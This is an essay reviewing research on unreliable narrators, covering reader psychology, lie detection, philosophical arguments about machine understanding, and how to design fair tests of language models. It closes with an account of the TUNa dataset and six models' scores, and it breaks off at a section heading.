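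Foy and colleagues then had Rodney say that it was raining, and changed the other stories in the same way. A new group of 56 readers slowed down when a claim turned out to be false, whoever had made it. The researchers concluded that readers accept a believable claim from anyone, and that the speaker's reputation matters only when the claim is unlikely. If so, a known liar can still deceive readers by telling believable lies.

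The two experiments also differed in another way. In one story from the first experiment, a mechanic known for cheating his customers tells a woman that her brakes need replacing. In the second, he tells her that the traffic will be bad. Worn brakes are as common as bad traffic, but he would make money only from the brakes. Readers may have doubted him about the brakes because he had a motive to lie, just as they doubt the nephew when he says the house was warm.

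These stories are also much easier than a novel with an unreliable narrator, because an impersonal narrator tells readers that Rodney has taken drugs and later tells them what is really in the yard. The experiments show that readers can use a warning about a speaker, but not that they can recognize an unreliable speaker without one.

Wertgen and Richter (2020), in *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information*, tested expertise instead of honesty. In their stories, an expert or a non-expert made either a true statement about the world or a false one, such as that the Atlantic is the biggest ocean. In one experiment, participants rated both the false statement and the speaker lower when the speaker was the expert. In another, participants' reading slowed more when the false statement came from the expert. Foy and colleagues had found that a sober witness made the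 wolves easier to accept. The results probably differ because there might be wolves in a yard, but the Atlantic is certainly not the biggest ocean. If the same holds for narrators, a blunder should hurt a sensible narrator's credibility more than a foolish one's.

Readers also use what they know about people to explain why those people disagree. In *Readers' Processing and Use of Source Information* (2019), people read conflicting claims by scientists. When the scientists differed in trustworthiness, readers were more likely to attribute the conflict to the scientists' motives, and they sided more with the scientist they trusted.

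Readers can notice an error in a story and still repeat it later as fact. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio, among others, had people read stories that contained false statements about the real world and later gave them a general knowledge quiz. Some readers gave the false answers from the stories, even to questions they would normally have got right. In experiments published in 2006, Marsh and Fazio found that warning readers about errors made no difference. Asking them to press a key whenever they spotted an error reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

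This is some evidence for trust by default. It also complicates Maier and Semeijn's account, in which readers store what is true in a story separately from their beliefs about the real world, because some of the fiction evidently affects those beliefs. But the quizzes tested knowledge of geography and history, not of the stories, and a reader who misremembers the size of the Atlantic may still know which character was lying.

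### How children learn that a speaker can be wrong

Three-year-olds have trouble rejecting false statements. According to *Epistemology for Beginners*, they keep believing a person who deliberately misleads them for as many as ten trials in a row. When asked to repeat a false statement, they tend to correct it, as if the speaker had said something true. Children become good at understanding, remembering and rejecting false statements at around age four or five.

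At about four, children also begin to pass the standard test of understanding that someone else can hold a false belief. A boy puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves, and his mother moves it while he is away. Younger children expect him to look where the chocolate is now, while older ones expect him to look in the cupboard. Other abilities develop at about the same time. In *Older but not younger preschoolers reject incorrect knowledge claims*, a speaker claimed to know about something the children could tell she hadn't seen, and only the older preschoolers reliably rejected the claim. O'Neill and Shultis found in *The Emergence of the Ability to Track a Character's Mental Perspective* that three-year-olds are just beginning to follow a character's thoughts to another place, and that five-year-olds do it as well as adults.

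Children can follow a story about a mistaken character before they can explain the mistake. In *Preschoolers' Development of Theory of Mind*, preschoolers arranged three pictures into a short episode. Some who didn't yet understand false belief could still make sense of episodes that depended on it. They might therefore follow "Little Red Riding Hood" without fully grasping that she takes the wolf for her grandmother. So a correct retelling of a plot is weak evidence that a child or a program understands who in the story is wrong.

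Children also learn to recognise lies earlier than irony. *The Development of Mandarin-Speaking Children's Comprehension of Irony* reports that 43 of the 48 children in the youngest group, and all the older children, understood a story about deception. Children usually begin to understand irony only at about six, when they can tell that a speaker who says something false is neither mistaken nor trying to deceive anyone.

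Picture books make an unreliable narrator easier to catch. GeekMom's *Critical Thinking With Unreliable Picture Book Narrators* (2017) describes reading Meg McKinlay's *No Bears* to a preschool class. Ella, the narrator, insists that there are no bears in her book, but a bear appears on the cover and plays an active part in the pictures. A child can tell that Ella is wrong by looking at the pictures. Readers of the nephew's story have only his words, and the experiments on young children don't show at what age anyone can correct a narrator from words alone.

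### Liars in life

People are not good at noticing lies in conversation, so they may not have a reliable skill to apply to narrators. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 studies in which more than 24,000 participants judged, without special training or equipment, whether other people were lying. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements as true but only 47 per cent of lies as lies, so they leaned towards believing people.

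Readers of fiction have a great advantage because authors usually want attentive readers to be able to catch the narrator. Christie made Sheppard write down when the letter arrived and when he left the study. A real murderer writing a false account would have left out one of the times. Liars remove as much of the evidence against them as they can, and the signs left in their behaviour are faint. In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had little or no connection with it.

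When people have independent evidence, they do much better. In 2006 Maria Hartwig and colleagues had 82 police trainees question students, half of whom had committed a mock theft. All the trainees had some evidence about the case, but some were trained to hold it back until the suspect had given an account, and then to compare the two. The trained group judged correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the untrained group. The trained group did roughly what the reader does with the nephew's washbasin, comparing a claim with a fact that the speaker didn't know would contradict it.

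Readers also have more time than the participants in most studies of lying, who watched or heard a stranger briefly. A reader spends hours with a narrator, can turn back to an earlier page, and knows that somebody chose every sentence. Success at detecting an unreliable narrator is therefore poor evidence of success at detecting a liar.

*Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* proposes applying the idea of unreliable narration to reviews, cover letters and college application essays. A self-deceived reviewer may give himself away as Stevens does in *The Remains of the Day*, but no novelist has made sure that readers have enough clues to notice.

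### The human baseline

A machine's results mean little without human results on the same texts. Those should show how often readers who don't know a story correctly doubt an unreliable narrator, and how often they wrongly doubt a reliable one. Both figures are needed because a reader who suspected every narrator would catch all the unreliable ones without distinguishing them from the reliable ones. None of the experiments above measured both. In the studies of lying, participants called 47 per cent of the lies lies, but they also called 39 per cent of the truths lies, so their judgements barely separated the two.

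To get these figures, a researcher could choose unfamiliar stories in which the author eventually settles what happened, and mix in similar stories with reliable narrators. Readers would all stop at the same points, before the truth is revealed, and say which claims they doubted and what they thought had really happened. The second answer would distinguish readers who had worked out the truth from those who only disliked the narrator, as many students disliked the bandit. Another group should rate the same claims without reading the stories, as in the experiment with Poe, to show how well people can judge them by common sense alone.

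Language models and human readers would also need the same instructions for a fair comparison. Sparks and Rapp's readers used what they knew about a speaker only when someone asked them for a judgement. Researchers who ask a model whether a narrator is reliable should compare its answers with those of people asked the same question. If they ask it only for a summary, they should compare that with summaries by people who had no warning about the narrator.

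The comparison also depends on which readers the model is measured against. Critics who have read a novel ten times can show what there is to find in it, but not what most readers find. Trained annotators can supply an answer key, but they know what they are looking for. The ten who labelled texts for *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, for example, were instructed to presume a narrator reliable. A fair baseline for a model that reads a story once would be a large group of ordinary adults who also read it once, but the existing experiments relied mostly on students and schoolchildren.

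Readers disagree about how to judge some narrators. A model that calls Dr Primrose a hypocrite agrees with most critics of the 1960s and disagrees with nearly all those of the previous century. Researchers should therefore compare the model's answers with the distribution of human answers. For example, 41 of the Tilburg students trusted the dead samurai most, and 13 cited the medium who spoke for him as a reason for distrust.

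## Why the task could test a machine's understanding, and what could spoil the test

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that held general information about restaurants and used it to answer questions about restaurant stories. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) gives the example of a man who orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate it, but people would answer that he didn't. A program like Schank's could give the same answer.

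Suppose that the waiter tells the story instead:

> He ate the whole hamburger and walked out without paying. Thirty years I've waited tables, and I never saw such cheek. Then I had to scrape the thing into the bin myself, black as a boot.

Most readers will conclude that the kitchen burned the hamburger, the customer left it, and the waiter is making excuses. The first version only requires the reader to fill a gap, while the waiter's version also requires the reader to reject a sentence.

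### The argument

The case for testing machines with narrators like the waiter has four steps:

1. The text doesn't contain the right answer, and it often contains the opposite. "He ate the whole hamburger" is in the text and false in the story.
2. Rewording the text therefore can't produce the right answer. To reach it, a reader must represent the events (a hamburger in the bin is not inside the customer), the narrator's mind (the waiter would rather blame the customer) and the author's purpose (the bin is there for the reader to notice).
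3. A program that reaches right answers about many unfamiliar stories must therefore have such representations and use them.
4. A program that has and uses them understands the stories.

Here, a representation is something inside the reader or program that stands for the events and can be used to draw further conclusions, such as that the customer left hungry.

Each of the three kinds of representation helps the reader differently. The reader can use the events to see that the waiter's first and last sentences can't both be true, and the waiter's motive to decide which to reject. The author's purpose makes it unlikely that the writer forgot what had happened to the hamburger. Readers of fiction remain aware that the characters and events are "invented by someone for some purposes", a phrase of Phelan's quoted in *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026).

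But a program could also get the waiter right with a cruder method, by assuming that when a narrator contradicts himself, the statement that makes him look worse is true. This rule also works for the farmhand and his henhouse. It doesn't help with Boffer Bings, who tells a consistent story and is proud of most of it, and it gives the wrong answer about a narrator who confesses falsely to protect someone. Right answers are therefore good evidence of representations only if the stories are varied.

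### Turing's oral examination

The mathematician Alan Turing imagined a similar test for poetry. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet out of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing (1950) replied that examiners already question people aloud to find out whether someone understands a thing or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

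Alan Turing imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet it had written, which begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner remarks that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick wouldn't mind the comparison, the machine explains that the phrase means a typical winter's day.

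An examiner could question a model about the waiter in the same way. What if he had scraped only a lettuce leaf into the bin? Would he tell the same story to the cook? Does he realise what his last sentence reveals? Each question changes something the first answer depended on, so memorising that answer doesn't help. A researcher who asks only one question loses this advantage. Turing's example would no longer work, because his paper is famous and both the sonnet and the machine's replies are very probably in a model's training data.

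A test with unreliable narrators concerns only what *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks. It does not address whether the program experiences anything. Turing likewise thought his question could be answered without first solving the mysteries of consciousness.

### Could a program pass without understanding?

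Searle, an American philosopher, argued that right answers could never show that a program understands. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English for matching Chinese symbols with one another. People outside send in a story and questions about it, all in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back symbols that, without his knowing it, answer the questions as well as a native speaker would. Searle argued that he would understand nothing of the story, and that a computer running the same rules would understand no more than he does.

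A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word of Chinese. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosophers David Cole and Ned Block have objected that the Chinese speaker would then be a second mind in the same head, which could understand Chinese even if Searle didn't. Other critics say that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour and should judge the room the same way, a position close to Turing's.

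Whoever is right about Searle's Chinese room argument, it has little bearing on the design of a test. Searle stipulated that nobody could tell the room's answers from a native speaker's, so no question, about narrators or anything else, could reveal a lack of understanding. His argument gives us no reason to choose a different test or to expect a language model to do badly on this one.

Block raised a more useful objection, because it concerns how a program gets its answers. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), he imagined programmers who list every conversation that could be typed in an hour with one party always replying sensibly. Their machine searches the list for conversations that begin with whatever the examiner has typed, picks one, and types the next line. It would reply sensibly to anything, yet Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it produces a clever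 pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's lack of intelligence shows in its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner workings.

No real program could store Block's list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, and even the tiny fraction that make sense would be far too many. Unfamiliar cases therefore expose a program that only looks up answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) gives the example of a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so can't supply 13 × 12.

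*Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One uses a table of measurements and scores 83 per cent on a test. The other computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance, and scores 76 per cent. The first program scores higher, but it fails for any time that isn't in its table.

### The functional reply

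Defenders of machine understanding can accept that a look-up table understands nothing. In their view, a program that answers new questions about new stories, explains its answers and revises them when the details change is doing what people do when they understand a story. Chen and colleagues call such accounts ability-based and contrast them with model-based accounts, in which understanding consists of having the right internal representations and a test score is only evidence of them.

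*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022), a survey written around the time ChatGPT appeared, set out both sides of the argument over whether language models understand language. Sceptics held that predicting words teaches a program the form of language but not its meaning, and that people readily see a mind in any machine that talks. Others cited the models' performance as evidence of understanding. The survey left open whether enormous systems of statistical correlations might produce abilities functionally equivalent to human understanding, and whether it would then still be right to call the correlations "spurious". In a 2022 poll of 480 researchers in natural language processing, 51 per cent agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49 per cent disagreed.

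*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the field remains deeply divided, even though models now draw many of the inferences that Grice described. For example, if someone praises a colleague only for always being on time, models can infer that the speaker may not think highly of that colleague.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction. He thinks that current systems often meet this standard, but in a "fractured" way that does little to unify what they have learned. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that we can't tell from a model's score whether it will get the next unusual case right, because a sound procedure and a set of shortcuts can produce the same score. They propose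 looking at how the model produced its answer.

Their leading example comes from an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. Researchers gave it a pregnant woman's symptoms and had it name one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and the choice depended on an internal feature that represented pre-eclampsia, a disease the description didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, a sign of a rival diagnosis. In a similar experiment with the waiter's story, researchers would look for a feature that represents an uneaten hamburger and check whether suppressing it changes the model's answer.

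Queloz and Beckmann add that many mechanisms contribute to each answer and some can override others, so a model may contain a sound procedure and still answer wrongly. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues against treating understanding as all or nothing and concluding from one kind of failure that a model understands nothing.

The ability-based and model-based accounts lead to much the same advice for test designers. A high score means little if a program could have earned it in some easier way, so researchers should rule out as many of those ways as possible.

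### Memorised criticism

The easiest way for a model to pass without understanding the narrator is to repeat what critics have said. The early models GPT and BERT both learned from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, and Roland and So cite an analysis by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic* which found that about a third of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA model were fiction. Models also train on large parts of the web, including reviews, plot summaries and study guides that name unreliable narrators and explain what they are hiding. A model that calls Stevens self-deceived may, like Block's chess player, be repeating what others worked out.

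Changing the characters' names does little to disguise a book, because the plot still identifies it. Choosing an obscure story may not help either, because someone may already have analyzed it at length. Branwen's essay on "Suzanne Delage", for example, is far longer than the story.

A researcher can sometimes expose a memorised answer by altering the text. For example, if Christie's Dr Sheppard left the study only two minutes after the letter arrived, a model that still reported ten missing minutes would be repeating someone else's observation. Without such a check, a correct reading of a famous book is weak evidence of either understanding or memorisation, since a model that has seen published criticism of the book might also have been able to reach that reading without it.

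### Questions that reveal the answer

Asking a model whether the waiter is reliable suggests that he may not be. Multiple-choice questions can reveal even more. If one of the options is "The customer left the hamburger and the waiter is blaming him", the model only has to recognise the interpretation it was supposed to work out.

The wording of a question can also mislead a model. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) describes 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars, some of which contain false assumptions. One quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "Excellent wretch!" and asks how it demonstrates his jealous suspicions. The ideal answer points out that Othello has no suspicions at that point. "Why did the customer refuse to pay for a meal he had eaten?" would set a similar trap, but it would test whether a model challenges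 the questioner, which is a different skill from doubting the waiter.

Asking "What happened to the hamburger?" avoids both problems, but a model may answer that the customer ate it and mean only that the waiter says so, just as a person summarising a novel often repeats the narrator's version without endorsing it. Asking "Did the customer really eat the hamburger?" removes that ambiguity, but the word "really" hints that the waiter's account may be false.

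### Suspicion of every narrator

A model that flags every narrator as unreliable will have a perfect hit rate (the share of unreliable narrators it flags) and the worst possible false-alarm rate (the share of reliable narrators it flags).

Psychologists who study detection combine the two rates in a measure of sensitivity called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose each narrator gives the model some amount of evidence of unreliability. The amounts form a bell curve for reliable narrators and another of the same width, but centered higher, for unreliable ones. The model flags a narrator when the evidence passes a threshold. d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Lowering the threshold raises both hits and false alarms but leaves d′ unchanged.

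If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then:

> d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a proportion p of the area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.282, and z(10%) is about −1.282.

A model that flags 90 per cent of unreliable narrators and 60 per cent of reliable ones has a d′ of 1.282 − 0.253, or about 1.03. A more cautious model that flags 70 per cent of unreliable narrators and 10 per cent of reliable ones has a d′ of 0.524 − (−1.282), or about 1.81. The cautious model catches fewer unreliable narrators but is much better at telling the two kinds apart.

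The share of correct answers is also a poor guide, because it depends on how many of the narrators are unreliable:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | d′ | Correct if half the narrators are unreliable | Correct if nine in ten are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 65% | 85% |
| Cautious | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 80% | 72% |

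When nine in ten narrators are unreliable, the share of correct answers ranks the three models in exactly the wrong order. The formula for d′ doesn't work when a rate is 100 per cent, because z is infinite there. Researchers usually adjust both rates slightly to avoid this, which gives the model that flags every narrator as unreliable a d′ of 0 if there are equal numbers of reliable and unreliable narrators. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, people judging lies had a d′ of only about 0.2.

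Small tests can't measure d′ precisely. With 20 narrators of each kind, the standard error of the difference in d′ between the suspicious and the cautious model is about 0.68, nearly as large as the difference, 0.78. With 100 of each kind, the standard error falls to about 0.30. A model can also catch narrators who misreport but miss those who underreport. A single d′ for the whole test wouldn't show this, so researchers should calculate it separately for each type.

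### Stock cues

A model can also have a high d′ because it reacts to superficial features that happen to go with unreliability. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a similar problem in another test, where BERT came close to human performance at choosing which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they altered the test to remove this pattern, BERT did no better than guessing.

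Fiction has many such patterns. Readers conventionally distrust narrators who insist that they are sane, address an imaginary jury or swear that they never touched the money. People who write stories for a test are likely to include these cues without thinking. A model might flag the waiter because he protests about the customer's cheek, and overlook the bin. If the reliable narrators come from another source, such as published memoirs, the model need only tell the sources apart.

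Researchers can check whether the words alone reveal the answer by testing whether a simple program that counts words can separate reliable from unreliable narrators. They can also give the model the questions without the stories and see how often it is right.

Human readers use cues all the time, and doing so is not itself a mistake. A reader of crime novels who hears of a rich aunt is right to pay closer attention. But it would be a mistake to accuse the nephew before finding evidence, such as the ice in the washbasin.

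### Disputed answers

Some stories have no answer key that everyone accepts. A researcher who marks the governess in *The Turn of the Screw* as unreliable will penalise a model for trusting her, a reading that good critics have defended for decades. Leaving out every disputed story would avoid the problem, but the only unreliable narrators left in the test would be those whose authors expose them clearly.

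Foster and colleagues handle small ambiguities by requiring answers to explain them. In one question, a speaker has a lot of backstory to tell, and the listener replies "Drop the lore man", which can mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out". An answer must explain both meanings to earn full credit. For literary questions with several reasonable interpretations, the assessors checked whether the answer covered the points that the question's author considered necessary. This works as long as the question's author has been fair to readings they don't share.

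If the test gives credit for uncertainty, a model could also score well by calling every story ambiguous. As with blanket suspicion, the remedy is to include stories where that answer is wrong.

### What a fair test needs

The stories must be new to the model. The safest method is to have writers produce them after the model's training data ends and keep them off the web until testing is over. Once researchers publish the stories, later models may train on them and on discussion of them, so the test needs new stories from time to time.

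Each unreliable narrator needs a reliable double. The waiter's takes one change, to his last sentence:

> Then I had to clear the plate myself, and he hadn't left so much as a lettuce leaf.

The waiter's manner, grievance and thirty years of service stay the same in both versions. A model that flags both waiters as unreliable is reacting to the voice, and a model that flags neither has overlooked the hamburger. If a model gets credit only when it judges both versions correctly, random guessing succeeds a quarter of the time instead of half. Some pairs should also reverse the usual cues, with a reliable narrator who rants and an unreliable one who is calm and precise.

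The questions should be identical for both versions and should not mention reliability. The researcher can mix the question of whether the customer ate the hamburger with questions about claims that are true in both versions, such as whether he paid. Questions about the waiter should come later or in a separate conversation, so that they can't influence the first answers. The researcher should also ask each question in more than one wording, because wording can affect the answers. Foster and colleagues repeated most of their questions in up to ten wordings.

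The model should also have to give its evidence. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) proposes a general framework for testing understanding in which the examiner can vary the questions, the acceptable answers and the explanations. For the waiter, a good explanation would include the sentence about the bin and the reason it conflicts with the first sentence. Someone must check the explanation against the text, because a model can invent a plausible one. In one of the LALA questions, a joke depends on "number" meaning both a telephone number and a showy shirt. One model explained the joke by referring to a vinyl record that appears nowhere in the question, and one of the two language models serving as judges gave the explanation full marks.

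A stronger check is to delete the sentence the model cites and ask again. If the model still answers that the customer left the hamburger, its answer did not depend on that sentence.

Finally, some versions should have no settled answer, and the model should get credit for leaving them open. The waiter's story becomes one of these with a different ending:

> The cook says he found a burnt one in the bin that night, but the cook has wanted me out for years.

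The cook may be telling the truth, or he may be trying to get the waiter sacked. With this ending added to the set, no blanket policy gets more than one version in three right:

| Ending | Right answer | Model that believes every narrator | Model that suspects every narrator | Model that calls everything ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The waiter bins a burnt hamburger | The customer didn't eat it | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
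| The plate is empty | The customer ate it | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| The cook accuses the waiter | The story leaves it open | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Before using the third version, the researcher should ask a group of people what they think happened. If nearly all of them believe the cook, the story isn't as open as its author supposed, and the answer key needs to change.

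## A labelled collection of unreliable narrators

Anneliese Brei of the University of North Carolina and four colleagues collected existing texts rather than writing new stories in matched pairs. They had people trained in literature label the narrators, then counted how often language models chose the same labels. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* describes the collection, which they named TUNa, short for Texts with Unreliable Narrators.

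### The texts and the annotators

TUNa contains 817 short texts in English, all in the first person:

- 499 snippets of fiction from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books that are out of copyright.
- 106 blog posts about personal experiences.
- 112 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on Reddit where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they behaved badly.
- 100 hotel reviews, from a set that other researchers had built for training programs to spot fake reviews. Brei's team took only the genuine ones.

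The ten annotators had degrees in English literature or were working towards them. They had to label each narrator from the text alone, without inventing details to fill gaps. Each text took about five minutes, and the researchers estimate that the whole job took 172 hours.

At least two annotators labelled every text separately. If they disagreed, they discussed it by message or video call, for up to 20 minutes when the narrator was very complicated. If they still disagreed, a third annotator decided.

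The researchers measured how well the two first opinions matched with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

> κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which two people agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. TUNa's simplest task has two labels, and about 60 per cent of the texts received one and 40 per cent the other. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent of the texts. The annotators' kappa on this task was 0.75, so their raw agreement was about 88 per cent, three-quarters of the way from 52 to 100. Kappa was 0.71 and 0.73 on the other two tasks, and the same arithmetic gives raw agreement of roughly 88 and 80 per cent.

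By convention, these values count as substantial agreement. They show that the annotators applied the definitions similarly, which could happen even if the definitions picked out the wrong narrators.

### Hansen's taxonomy

The definitions come from a 2007 article by Per Krogh Hansen, who distinguished four kinds of unreliability. TUNa uses three of them, each as a separate task. A narrator can be unreliable on one task and reliable on the others.

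**Verbal tics.** Hansen called unreliability *intranarrational* when the evidence is in the narrator's own words. TUNa's annotators looked for seven verbal tics: hedging ("I think", "maybe"), a defensive tone, digressions, inconsistencies, admissions of fault or bias, admissions of a poor memory, and warnings that the story may be hard to believe. A narrator with even one tic counts as unreliable. In one snippet, an angry traveller refuses to leave a wharf until somebody finds his second trunk, and stops to ask where his listener learned French. The annotators labelled it with a defensive tone and a digression.

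**Contradiction.** In *internarrational* unreliability, another voice undermines the narrator. For Hansen, as Shen summarises him in *Unreliability*, that voice is a second narrator whose version of events exposes the first. TUNa accepts a contradiction from any character. In an example the researchers made up, a narrator is about to sign what he thinks is a wonderful offer when he hears a judge across the room call the people behind it scammers.

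This task has a second label for unreliable narrators, which applies to those who describe an unreliable past self and give no sign of having changed. In the researchers' example, a man recalls that he used to be crazy and adds that those were good times. The grown Pip of *Great Expectations* would not get this label, because the way he tells the story shows how much he has changed since boyhood.

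**Stock types.** In *intertextual* unreliability, the narrator resembles a familiar kind of unreliable character. TUNa takes four types from Riggan, and the researchers illustrate them with well-known books:

| Type | Main characteristic | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Naïf | Doesn't understand the wrongs around them | Huck Finn decides that doing right is more trouble than doing wrong |
| Madman | Is highly emotional and feels persecuted or shut out | Gogol's clerk accuses a dog of lying and the chief clerk of plotting |
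| Pícaro | Lives by cunning and justifies it | Defoe's Moll Flanders boasts that Newgate prison has never seen her |
| Clown | Reinterprets a conflict, often from behind a mask | Sterne's Tristram Shandy asks readers to bear with his fool's cap |

Hansen's fourth kind, *extratextual* unreliability, depends on what a reader brings to the text. Leaving it out makes sense for a test with one right answer per text. Shen thinks it doesn't belong with the other three, because it classifies readers' knowledge rather than features of the text, and because readers with different assumptions may interpret the same verbal tic or contradiction differently.

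The four sources produced very different shares of unreliable narrators:

| Source | Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | Verbal tics | Contradiction or unchanged past self | Stock type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 194 | 53% | 17% | 53% |
| Blog posts | 315 | 71% | 40% | 59% |
| Reddit posts | 397 | 87% | 72% | 86% |
| Hotel reviews | 157 | 52% | 7% | 37% |

### How the models learned the task

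The researchers tested six large language models. Four had freely available weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 medium), and two came from OpenAI (GPT-4o mini and o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers). Each model received the definitions and a text, and had to reply with only the letter of a label.

In the zero-shot setting, the instructions included no labelled examples. In two others, they included one or three examples of each label. The researchers also fine-tuned the four open models, which means they trained them further on 373 of the fiction snippets. Ordinary fine-tuning used the snippets in no special order, while curriculum learning started with the easier half. To rank the snippets, the researchers had a model count the traits of each label in a snippet, and treated a snippet as easy if few labels were plausible. A narrator with signs of both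 the madman and the clown counted as harder than one who was only naive.

They then tested the models on the other 126 fiction snippets and on all the blog posts, Reddit posts and reviews. Because the training used only fiction, the other three sources showed whether what the models learned carried over to everyday writing.

### Macro-F1

The researchers scored the models by macro-F1. For each label, F1 combines the cases the model got right with the two ways of being wrong:

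> F1 = 2 × right calls / (2 × right calls + wrong calls + missed cases)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels, and it usually runs from 0 to 100. Suppose two of ten narrators are unreliable. A model calls three unreliable and is right about one.

| Label | Right calls | Wrong calls | Missed cases | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 / 5 = 40 |
| Reliable | 6 | 1 | 2 | 12 / 15 = 80 |

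The model labels seven narrators in ten correctly and has a macro-F1 of 60. A model that called all ten reliable would get eight right, but its F1 would be 89 for the reliable narrators and 0 for the unreliable ones, giving a macro-F1 of 44. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, so ignoring a rare label lowers it sharply. Unlike d′, it changes with the mix of labels in the test, so a score means little until we know what guessing would score on the same texts.

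The label counts make it possible to estimate that. The table compares two kinds of guessing with the models' scores, averaged over the four sources:

| Task | Random guessing | Commonest label every time | Best model | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal tics (2 labels) | 47 | 41 | 64 | 42 to 44 |
| Contradiction (3 labels) | 26 | 26 | 36 | 27 to 32 |
| Stock types (5 labels) | 18 | 11 | 31 | 17 to 20 |

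Llama 3.3 70B, with one example of each label, scored best on verbal tics and on stock types. Phi-3 medium, after ordinary fine-tuning, scored best on contradiction. Each of these scores is the highest of 26 combinations of model and setting, so luck probably inflated them a little. The best models did better than guessing on all three tasks, but not by much.

The table gives a range for o3-mini because its score depended on the number of examples. For stock types, the researchers summarize its score as about 15 to 17, but those figures are nearly the same as its scores on hotel reviews alone. Its published scores on the four sources average 17 to 20.

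No single way of teaching the task worked best. Curriculum learning raised Llama 3.1 8B from 49 to 57 on verbal tics and from 24 to 34 on contradiction. Across the four open models, curriculum learning beat ordinary fine-tuning in 8 of the 12 comparisons. But Phi-3 medium did best on verbal tics with no examples, scoring 60, and dropped to 45 with examples. What the models learned from fiction carried over to other sources to some extent. After curriculum learning on novels and stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 59 on verbal tics in new fiction and between 50 and 67 on the other sources. But on stock types it scored 27 on fiction and only 13 on Reddit posts.

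### Models that gave everyone the same label

Several of the published scores are almost exactly what a model would get by giving every narrator the same label. On the contradiction task, 112 of the 126 fiction test snippets are labelled "reliable". A program that always answered "reliable" would be right 89 per cent of the time and have a macro-F1 of 31.37. The much smaller BERT, which the researchers trained for comparison, also scored 31.37.

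The match holds for the other sources too. Always answering "reliable" earns an average of 25.76 on contradiction and 11.12 on stock types, the same as BERT's averages. BERT almost certainly learned to label every narrator reliable. Fine-tuned Mistral 7B did the same on the contradiction task, scoring within a tenth of a point of this policy on each of the four sources. Given one example per label, o3-mini seems to have labelled every hotel guest reliable on that task, which was correct for 93% of them.

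Other models probably labelled nearly every Reddit post unreliable. Labelling every post that way would score 46.4 on verbal tics, and Llama 3.3 70B with no examples, Mistral after curriculum learning and Phi-3 with three examples all scored between 46.2 and 46.5.

This may also explain why o3-mini did worse than random guessing on verbal tics, since a model that heavily favours one label scores lower than one that guesses. Or o3-mini may have disagreed with the annotators about what counts as a tic. The researchers published scores for each label only for Llama 3.1 8B. After curriculum learning, its F1 on the contradiction task was 78 for reliable narrators, 39 for contradicted ones and 3 for those with an unchanged past self. It had barely learned to recognise the last group, which made up only 41 of its 373 training snippets.

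### Where the models went wrong

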